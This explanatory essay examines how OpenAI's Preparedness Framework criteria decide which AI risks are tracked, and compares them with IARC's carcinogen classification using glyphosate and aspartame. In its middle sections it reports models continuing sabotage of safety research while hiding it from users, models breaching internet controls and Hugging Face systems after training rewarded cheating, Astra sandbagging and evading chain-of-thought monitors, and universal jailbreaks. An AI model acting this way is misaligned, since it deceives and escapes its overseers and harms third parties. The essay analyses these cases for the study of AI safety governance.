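# How eligibility criteria for tracked risk categories decide what frontier AI laboratories monitor

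## What a tracked category is and how a hazard becomes one

A tracked category is an area of AI capability, such as cybersecurity, that an AI company tests in each major model because a model strong enough in that area could cause a disaster or help someone else cause one. The term is OpenAI's. The company currently has three tracked categories and uses five criteria to decide what to include.

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 several of them have published frontier safety frameworks, policies in which they name the severe risks they test for and commit to certain steps if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta's the Frontier AI Framework and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework.

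The list inside a framework works much like a risk register, which is a list of things that could go badly wrong for an organisation or a country, usually with an estimate of how likely and how bad each one is. Governments keep registers of floods, pandemics and power cuts. Listing a hazard normally means that somebody has to test for it, report on it or control it. People may still work on an unlisted hazard, but the register does not require it.

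Specialists in this field distinguish a hazard, which is something able to cause harm, from risk, which is how likely and how large the harm is in actual conditions. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on the state of the valve and the distance to the nearest houses. Likewise, a model's ability to coach a beginner through making a pathogen is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model, which requests it refuses and what else the beginner would need.

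OpenAI's list consists of capabilities, which are hazards. The company estimates how likely severe harm is with safeguards in place only when it considers a particular release. But some of the criteria for listing a capability already depend on actual conditions, such as whether people could do the same damage without AI.

### From a capability to a category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, 15 April 2025) assumes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

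The process begins with a candidate, a capability of frontier models that might be dangerous. OpenAI conducts what it calls a holistic risk assessment to decide whether the capability presents a real risk of severe harm. The company draws on its own research and, "where appropriate", on outside academics, independent experts, industry bodies, the US government and its partners, and legal or policy mandates. Version 2 contains no formula for weighing these sources, so OpenAI relies on judgement.

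If OpenAI finds no real risk of severe harm, the capability stays outside the framework. The company may still act on it, since its other safety policies cover many lesser harms. If OpenAI does find such a risk, it "may decide" to monitor the capability in one of two ways:

- as a Tracked Category, which it measures for every covered deployment (every new frontier model that it plans to release, for example) and for which it prepares safeguards in advance;
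- as a Research Category, which it studies without setting separate capability thresholds for it.

The five criteria separate Tracked Categories from Research Categories. OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets them, and defines Research Categories as capabilities that do not meet them but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Together, these definitions make the criteria both necessary and sufficient for tracking. A capability that fails the criteria does not automatically become a Research Category, because OpenAI reserves those for areas where it thinks work is necessary now. A capability can therefore also drop out of the framework at this stage.

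Once a category is on the tracked list, OpenAI writes a threat model that describes who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and with what help from the AI. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves the threat model. OpenAI derives two capability thresholds from it. An AI model at the High threshold could significantly widen existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical threshold could open a new route without ready precedent.

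### The five criteria

In close paraphrase, OpenAI requires that a risk be:

1. Plausible. It must be possible to identify a causal pathway to a severe harm in the capability area, and frontier AI must enable that pathway.
2. Measurable. OpenAI can construct or adopt capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) that measure capabilities which "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
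3. Severe. The capability area contains a plausible threat model that would create severe harm, as defined above.
4. Net new. Nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described with existing tools and resources but without frontier AI. "As described" includes the scale of the harm, the kind of attacker and the cost. OpenAI gives the tools available as of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
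5. Instantaneous or irremediable. Once the outcome happens, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy them.

On a literal reading, a single risk must meet all five criteria, so an area cannot qualify by containing one risk that is measurable and another that is severe. One risk that meets all five is enough for the whole area to qualify.

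A harm meets the last criterion if it is either sudden or irreparable. It fails only if it is both gradual and, at least in principle, reparable.

The fourth criterion is also looser than its name suggests. Biological weapons are much older than AI, but an attack by a novice may still count as net new if the novice could not have carried it out with the tools of 2021. The second criterion differs somewhat from the others because it depends on the state of testing as well as on the harm. A danger could meet the other four criteria and fail this one because no good test for it exists.

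OpenAI did not devise the criteria entirely by itself. In a footnote it credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with having informed them "in part".

AI self-improvement shows how OpenAI applies its criteria. The term refers to an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Version 2 made it a separate category on the ground that it presents a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". In the pathway OpenAI describes, automated research makes capabilities grow faster, new dangers then appear more quickly than OpenAI's oversight can find and contain them, and the possible result is a loss of human control. OpenAI notes that the evaluations for self-improvement differ from those for other kinds of autonomy. It is least explicit about severity: it expects consequences that could be severely harmful but are also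 "hard-to-predict", and gives no estimate of deaths or damage. A hazard can evidently qualify without a detailed account of how thousands of people would die, provided that OpenAI finds the general pathway convincing.

### What is on the lists

The three Tracked Categories in version 2 are Biological and Chemical capabilities, Cybersecurity capabilities and AI Self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it wrote that it expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including from these capabilities. It also described the Tracked Categories as areas where it already has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

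OpenAI tracks biological and chemical hazards as a single category. Because biological threats could be more severe, it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses their results as indicators for the whole category.

There are five Research Categories:

- Long-range Autonomy: carrying out, without human direction, a chain of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.
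- Sandbagging: performing quite differently in safety or capability tests from how the model performs in real conditions, which makes the tests invalid.
- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, gathering resources and committing illegal acts that together amount to severe harm, all without drawing on capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere.
- Undermining Safeguards: working against the model's own safeguards, for instance through deception, collusion with the models that oversee it, or weaknesses planted in safeguard code.
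- Nuclear and Radiological: giving meaningful help towards a radiological threat, or enabling or significantly speeding up work on a nuclear one without detection.

OpenAI gives two general reasons for making a capability a research category. Some capabilities need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Sandbagging seems to belong to the second group, because a model that hides its abilities in a test does no direct harm but could lead OpenAI to release something dangerous.

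OpenAI argues that building a working nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It does not state which of the five criteria nuclear risks fail. Measurability is the most likely one. Severity is clearly not the reason, since OpenAI rates nuclear risks as much more severe than radiological ones.

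An area does not have to remain a Research Category. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for each area and to reviewing the findings periodically. For Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, it lists converting the area to a Tracked Category as the potential response.

### The 2023 list

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, tracked four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had split two of these areas and moved persuasion to other company policies.

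| Tracked in December 2023 | Place in version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| CBRN threats | Biological and Chemical: Tracked Category; Nuclear and Radiological: Research Category |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | AI Self-improvement: Tracked Category; Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation: Research Categories |

The 2023 document had no eligibility criteria like the later five. OpenAI gave practical reasons for its grouping. Separate categories let it test versions of a model specially tuned for each field, assign specialists to each set of tests, and design safeguards for one danger without restricting everything else. It also wanted a fairly compact list, and chose the four areas in an effort to find the "minimal set" of tripwires that would have to be present in any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

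A list of tripwires is meant to be comprehensive, so it has a fault if a catastrophe could happen without setting off any of them. A list based on entry conditions can correctly leave out a serious hazard that fails one of the conditions. The 2025 approach has the advantage that outsiders can see the grounds on which OpenAI is supposed to decide, and can dispute a particular decision in the same terms. In 2023 they had little more to go on than the company's sense of which scenarios were imaginable.

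OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and it set up a workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The company promised to assess continually whether the list needed a new category, partly by following research and monitoring how people misused its models. Version 2 has no section on unknown unknowns, but it commits OpenAI to reviewing the Tracked Categories periodically, or when the company learns significant new information. The Research Categories cover some of what the workstream covered, but only for hazards that have already been identified.

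OpenAI also changed how it defines the categories. In 2023 it called them "Tracked Risk Categories" and graded each from low to critical, both before and after safeguards. In 2025 it defined them by capability, kept the High and Critical thresholds, and dropped the two lower grades, which it said had played no operational part in the work. The 2025 list is closer to a list of hazards, and OpenAI considers risk later, when it decides about safeguards.

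### Which version is in force

Version 2 still appears to be in force in early December 2026, although OpenAI has said that it will change it. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, after a security breach by one of its models and early signs that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the post, the company promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect future models, but it gave no date and did not mention the five criteria. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the same day that a rewrite was under way and described most of the framework as dating back to 2023, although the criteria first appeared in April 2025.

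OpenAI has kept using version 2 since then. In 2023 the Critical threshold for cybersecurity required a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 wording narrowed this to many hardened, critical systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied that wording on 1 September and concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 17 November, has sections on the same three Tracked Categories. According to the ratings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of that report by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, both new models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in the biological and chemical category, and Astra alone reached High in self-improvement. No successor to the framework has come to light, and whether a future one will keep the criteria is unknown.

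OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has its own list of risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

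The five criteria therefore still determine what OpenAI tracks under its own policy. A risk has to meet all five, so failing even one is enough to leave a hazard untracked.

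## What listing a hazard changes inside a laboratory

When OpenAI tracks a capability, it has to test for it in every model the framework covers, report the results to a committee, decide whether the model has reached a threshold and, if it has, show that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also works on many risks it does not track, but it has more freedom to decide what a bad result means for those risks.

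### From test to release

OpenAI first runs every covered model through automated tests it calls Scalable Evaluations, which measure abilities that serve as proxies for the dangerous one. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. To get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, the testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

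Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence. Extra evidence comes from a Deep Dive, a slower study such as a laboratory trial, probing by human experts or an assessment by an outside organisation. When deciding the rating, the group considers how sound the tests are as well as the scores.

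If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways this release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI mainly considers harm caused by a malicious user or by a misaligned model acting on its own. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends for or against release, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

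OpenAI's duties grow with the rating and differ between categories. A High rating in biology requires tighter security and, before release, protection against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires protection against a misaligned model before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only tighter security. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

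The last step is to publish the findings in the model's system card. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its tests, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact details. When it announced version 2, OpenAI said it would keep publishing such findings with each frontier release.

### What a Research Category gets

OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its work on Research Categories "where feasible". Since these categories have no capability thresholds, no result automatically holds up a release. Several of the planned responses apply only once a model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category. For example, OpenAI then requires a safeguards report on misalignment, and the safeguards must withstand any ability to undermine them that testers have found.

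OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers three models, Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. It updates two of the five Research Categories, Undermining Safeguards and Sandbagging, with findings from outside testers. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Sol into situations where sabotage of AI safety research had already begun. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those it did not tell the user. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not drop. OpenAI reported these results without a passing threshold.

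### Two kinds of risk in one system card

OpenAI handles risks outside the framework through its usage policies, misuse investigations and ordinary safety tests. One such risk is emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania to its routine benchmarks.

The GPT-5.6 card reports tests of the same models for a risk OpenAI tracks, cybersecurity, and an untracked one, harm to users in distress, so the two can be compared directly.

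OpenAI rated all three models High in cybersecurity. To find out whether Sol was Critical, OpenAI ran it for days against widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol found credible flaws but never turned them into a complete working attack. The security company Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding new flaws in current products, and it solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The simulated network was much simpler than a real company's. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical, and that the two weaker models must be as well.

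| | Cybersecurity | Mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Six by OpenAI and two outside evaluations | Simulated long conversations with difficult users |
| Published thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Result for Sol | High | 99.1%, 95.3% and 85.6% of replies within policy |
| Tests of the safeguards | Over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks, four private testing organisations and the UK AI Security Institute | None described |
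| Basis for release | Safeguards Report and a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | General safety policies |

The self-harm figure means that about one reply in seven broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 97.7% and GPT-5.5 86.8% on the same test, and that the smaller Terra scored 94.7%, higher than Sol. OpenAI did not comment on the drop. Elsewhere in the card, it refers to a "safety bar" that its models have to meet, but it does not say what score on this test would fall below that bar.

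The test consists of deliberately hard cases, so the error rate in ordinary use is far lower. OpenAI also reran a sample of past GPT-5.5 conversations using Sol, and predicted from the results that unacceptable replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The self-harm result is therefore weak evidence that Sol was more dangerous for most users. But an outsider cannot tell how bad a score would have made OpenAI delay the release.

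OpenAI does put effort into risks it leaves untracked. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes building stricter rules for users under 18, including rules on emotional reliance, into the training of the company's next model. Astra scored better than Sol in all six areas OpenAI tested for this age group.

Tracking also doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are methods of bypassing the safeguards across many different requests. It often needed only hours, and it expected to find more. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, judged the safeguards sufficient and released the models. In this case, tracking obliged OpenAI to look for the weakness and make an explicit decision about it.

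### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model the company never meant to release did most of this, and Sol played a smaller part. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

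OpenAI already had systems that monitored a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. OpenAI concentrated them on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads" because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. The monitors did not cover all tool-using training and inference (running a trained model), and they were not running on the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

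Ranking workloads by priority had therefore left a gap, but OpenAI's account does not show that the five criteria, which are used to sort hazards, caused it. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, and the breach happened during cybersecurity tests. To see what the models could do, OpenAI had run those tests with fewer safeguards than its products have.

The company names several other causes. Training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, many test tasks seemed impossible to solve honestly, and the software around the test environment had unknown flaws. Staff were also slow to act on warnings. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

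There may still be an indirect link. OpenAI lists undermining safeguards and acting for long periods without direction as Research Categories. If it had tracked them instead, it might have monitored for them more widely. This is a guess, and the rules for a High cybersecurity rating already called for protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use.

After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Simple detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false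 alarm.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. That overhead gives a laboratory a strong reason to watch some activities more closely than others, and it chooses them based on where it thinks the danger lies.

### Astra reaches Critical

Less than three weeks after OpenAI traced the breach to its own models, it had to apply the strictest part of the framework for the first time. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the incident. OpenAI did not need to confirm the capabilities before acting, because version 2 requires extra safeguards even for a model that it only forecasts will reach Critical.

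OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, including ordinary internal use. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

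OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It is unclear how much of this slowdown came from the listing, because OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results together, and later described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The listing is more clearly linked to the controls on Astra's use inside the company, which OpenAI says the framework required.

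It is also unclear how closely OpenAI followed its own framework. Version 2 requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. This is consistent with the rule if those controls are the ones the rule requires, but OpenAI did not say in its August announcements whether they are. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra under the existing version.

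By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of a model's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials it produced complete attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system, which Sol had failed to do in July.

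OpenAI released the model two days later. A Critical rating does not forbid release if the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership consider the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI had strengthened them considerably. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI now also monitors all customer use of Astra with tools, and it warned customers that false alarms might interrupt legitimate work. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. That restriction had a commercial cost, because OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

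One of the new safeguards had a known weakness on the day of release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. These abilities fall under Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards. OpenAI has to consider them when it judges whether Astra's safeguards are sufficient, but because both are Research Categories, it has set no level at which these abilities alone would require a halt.

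## "Plausible": how much evidence a hazard needs, and how carcinogens are classified

OpenAI's first criterion requires a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. The company's tests for biological weapons illustrate such a pathway by covering five stages of an attack: forming a plan, acquiring materials, producing the agent in quantity, formulating it and releasing it. The hazard is plausible if experts find each stage believable and can say where the model would help.

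The criterion is lenient in that the harm does not need to have happened before. OpenAI writes in a footnote that past experience is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

The plausibility criterion is much harder to meet for a hazard that nobody can describe step by step. Unknown hazards fail automatically because no one has thought of a pathway for them. The criterion is also hard to meet for harms with many joint causes. Suppose that trust in elections falls over ten years, partly because of AI-written propaganda and partly because of partisan media, economic trouble and real scandals. AI may well have made things worse, but the step it enabled would be hard to identify. The same goes for gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence over society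 as AI takes over more of its work.

OpenAI does not specify how much evidence a pathway needs to count as plausible, but it has excluded capabilities for having too little. In 2025 it kept Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation off the tracked list because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", without describing what a mature one would contain. Cancer researchers have argued about a similar question for half a century and have written rules for answering it.

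### How IARC chooses and classifies agents

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has assessed more than a thousand possible causes of cancer since the early 1970s. It calls them agents, and they include chemicals, viruses, radiation and occupations such as painting.

IARC (2019) makes the usual distinction between hazard and risk in the Preamble, its rules for these assessments, and limits itself to identifying hazards. It makes no recommendations about regulation, which it regards as the job of governments and other organisations.

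About every five years, IARC asks an advisory group which agents it should review. Scientists, government agencies and, since 2003, the public can nominate candidates. A new agent is eligible if people might be exposed to it and there is some evidence on whether it causes cancer. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the advisory group that reported in 2019 did not recommend nominees without such evidence. IARC then picks from the recommendations and can add another agent if a new hazard seems urgent.

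This selection relies on judgement. In 2018, the American chemical industry's trade association asked IARC to screen candidates with a scoring system (ACC, 2018), but the selection rules IARC adopted in 2019 do not include one.

For each volume of assessments, a working group of scientists meets in Lyon for about eight days. Experts with a conflict of interest can share what they know but cannot take part in the evaluation. The working group grades three kinds of evidence:

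- Cancer in humans. The evidence is "sufficient" if studies have established a causal link and ruled out chance, bias and confounding (some other factor that explains the link) with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the studies cannot rule those out.
- Cancer in animals. Sufficient evidence usually means extra tumours in at least two species, or in two independent studies of one species.
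- Mechanisms, meaning how the agent acts in the body. The evidence is "strong" if several experimental systems give consistent results, for example that the agent damages DNA.

The working group then combines the grades to place the agent in one of four groups.

| Group | Meaning | Usual basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence | Tobacco smoking, processed meat |
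| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence | Glyphosate, atrazine |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three | Aspartame, vinclozolin |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else | Coffee |

Group 2A also requires at least one of the two findings to come from exposed people or from human cells or tissues. IARC applied this condition in 2025 when it evaluated three pesticides. *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (2025), a summary of the results, lists sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence in experimental systems for all three. IARC put atrazine and alachlor in Group 2A because they also had limited evidence in humans, and put vinclozolin, which lacked that evidence, in Group 2B.

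The groups rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence that each causes cancer is convincing, although smoking kills far more people. According to the Preamble, Group 3 often means that there are significant gaps in research, and it does not mean that an agent is safe.

IARC can put an agent in Group 1 without knowing how it causes cancer. This helps with a disease that has many causes, since epidemiologists can compare exposed and unexposed populations without explaining any one person's tumour. OpenAI's criterion is almost the reverse, because a causal pathway to harm is enough even if no harm has occurred. An observed harm that people cannot trace to AI would have trouble qualifying.

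IARC's approach is slow, however. IARC (2019) pointed out in its advisory group's report on the Preamble that human studies exist only where people have already been exposed and researchers have followed them for long enough. Newer agents may have no useful human studies. A laboratory that required this kind of evidence about AI-assisted pandemics would have to wait until one had happened. Animal and mechanistic studies allow IARC to act earlier, and capability evaluations do something similar for AI by providing indirect evidence about a harm that nobody can ethically test directly.

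### Glyphosate

In March 2015 IARC placed glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup and many other weedkillers, in Group 2A. Its working group found limited evidence, mostly from studies of farm workers, that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The group also found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it damages DNA and causes oxidative stress, a harmful chemical imbalance in cells.

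Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. IARC had used only publicly available studies and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, whereas EFSA assessed the active ingredient and also had unpublished studies from manufacturers. They also disagreed about the animal tumours. EFSA thought these were probably due to chance, since they did not rise consistently with the dose and similar numbers had appeared in untreated animals in earlier experiments.

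IARC and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) disagree mainly about what the evidence on glyphosate shows. The disagreement is often explained by saying that IARC assesses hazards while regulators assess risks, which is at best half right. EFSA's *Glyphosate*, an overview of the European process, describes how EFSA assesses risk while ECHA assesses hazard without considering how likely exposure is, so ECHA's question is close to IARC's. Yet ECHA's committee concluded in May 2022, as it had in 2017, that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. ECHA (2022) defended the finding against criticism from a campaign group, stating that the committee had carried out a wide-ranging review and considered every comment from its public consultation.

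Critics have also accused IARC of choosing its evidence selectively. A 2017 Reuters investigation, covered in The Scientist's *WHO Cherry-Picked Data on Pesticide, Investigation Finds*, reported that IARC had removed contrary evidence from its assessment. IARC (2017) rejected what it called false claims and misrepresentations, and its director answered questions from a committee of the US Congress. Also in 2017, the Agricultural Health Study, which follows more than 50,000 American pesticide applicators, reported no overall association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. IARC has not changed its classification.

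In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported more tumours of several types in rats given glyphosate from before birth until they were two years old, at doses that included the daily intake the EU considers acceptable for humans. The German regulator BfR replied that the study was hard to compare with earlier long-term studies, and asked for the raw data and a proper comparison with untreated animals from past experiments. The European agencies met the institute's scientists in December and sent them further questions in February, according to minutes published by EFSA (2026). On 8 September 2026 ECHA's committee decided that the study did not change its conclusion (Henderson, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, 2026). Glyphosate remains approved in the EU until December 2033.

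American agencies are still debating glyphosate's safety. In September, Gillam reported in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (2026) that the government was widening its scientific review. In November, researchers at the National Institutes of Health released three analyses of existing studies. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, described strong evidence in animals and less consistent evidence in people. The blogger Health Nerd objected in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) that the analyses contained no new data and that the existing data did not support much of a link.

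IARC's classification also encouraged thousands of lawsuits against Monsanto, the maker of Roundup. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, won a US Supreme Court case in June 2026, but the case concerned who has authority over the matter, not whether glyphosate causes cancer (Maurin, *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht*, 2026). In November a Missouri court gave final approval to a $7.25 billion settlement (Aidala, *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement*, 2026). So a hazard finding can be very expensive even though it doesn't estimate the risk.

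### Aspartame

The difference between hazard and risk explains more in the case of aspartame, an artificial sweetener. In July 2023, IARC placed aspartame in Group 2B on the same day that the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) published a separate assessment.

IARC found limited evidence in humans that aspartame causes one kind of liver cancer. The evidence came from three studies that measured how much artificially sweetened drink people consumed, as a stand-in for aspartame intake. The working group considered a causal link credible but could not rule out chance, bias or confounding. The animal and mechanistic evidence was also limited. Under IARC's rules, limited human evidence alone is enough for Group 2B.

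JECFA's job was to decide how much aspartame people can safely consume. It left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, where it had been since 1981. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, that is 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet drink contains perhaps 200 to 300 milligrams, so they would need to drink more than nine to fourteen cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food.

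JECFA was also more sceptical of the cancer studies. It found the evidence of a link in humans unconvincing and noted that the gut breaks aspartame down completely into substances people also get from ordinary food. The US Food and Drug Administration said soon afterwards that it disagreed with IARC's reading of the studies, and it did not restrict the sweetener.

Both official conclusions can be true. There may be weak evidence that aspartame can cause cancer and still no good reason to change the limit. But "possibly carcinogenic" was a more eye-catching headline than the number of cans, and many people who saw it were probably more worried than either committee was.

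### Do hazard lists mislead?

In *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded and serve neither science nor society* (2016), Boobis and fellow toxicologists trace hazard-based classification to a 1970s belief that chemicals divide neatly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. They object that it puts agents with very different potencies, such as processed meat and mustard gas, into one category. They think this causes health scares, wastes money on unnecessary research and drives useful products off the market. They want assessors to consider hazard, dose and exposure together.

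In a related complaint, IADC (2019), an association of lawyers who defend companies, objected that IARC has no way to classify an agent as not carcinogenic, since it abolished the category "probably not carcinogenic to humans" in 2019. IARC can now add a sentence to a Group 3 evaluation saying that an agent is well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity. This helps somewhat, but the agent remains in the same group as substances that nobody has studied properly.

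Pearce and colleagues had defended IARC a year before Boobis and colleagues wrote, in *IARC Monographs: 40 Years of Evaluating Carcinogenic Hazards to Humans* (2015), which more than a hundred scientists signed. They examined complaints that working groups were biased or overlooked weaknesses in studies, and found them unconvincing. They argued that some scientists will disagree with any evaluation, and that this does not show the process has failed. They also noted that IARC had put about half of the agents it had evaluated by then in Group 3 rather than calling them carcinogens, even though it mostly chooses agents that somebody already suspects.

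The critics are right that IARC's groups confuse people, because the labels sound like levels of danger when they are not. But hazard, dose and exposure can only be considered together if someone has measured the dose and exposure. IARC lists hazards with apparently low risks because many people may be exposed at low levels, and because in many populations nobody knows how high the exposure is. Diffuse harm goes unnoticed in those circumstances. If IARC could not list a hazard without a reliable risk estimate, there would be less reason for anyone to produce one.

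### One gate or two

IARC can therefore list a hazard before anyone has estimated how large the risk is. Other bodies estimate that afterwards and may decide, as JECFA did, that no further action is necessary. OpenAI considers hazard and risk at the same time, because its plausible pathway criterion is mostly about hazard but its criteria on severity and novelty also cover risk in actual conditions.

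A well-established hazard can go untracked because its size is unknown. Suppose good studies showed that long conversations with chatbots worsen delusions in some users, but nobody knew how many users or how badly. IARC's method would allow an assessor to record the hazard and grade the evidence, and leave others to estimate its size. Under OpenAI's criteria, it would stay untracked until someone could show that it was capable of causing severe harm.

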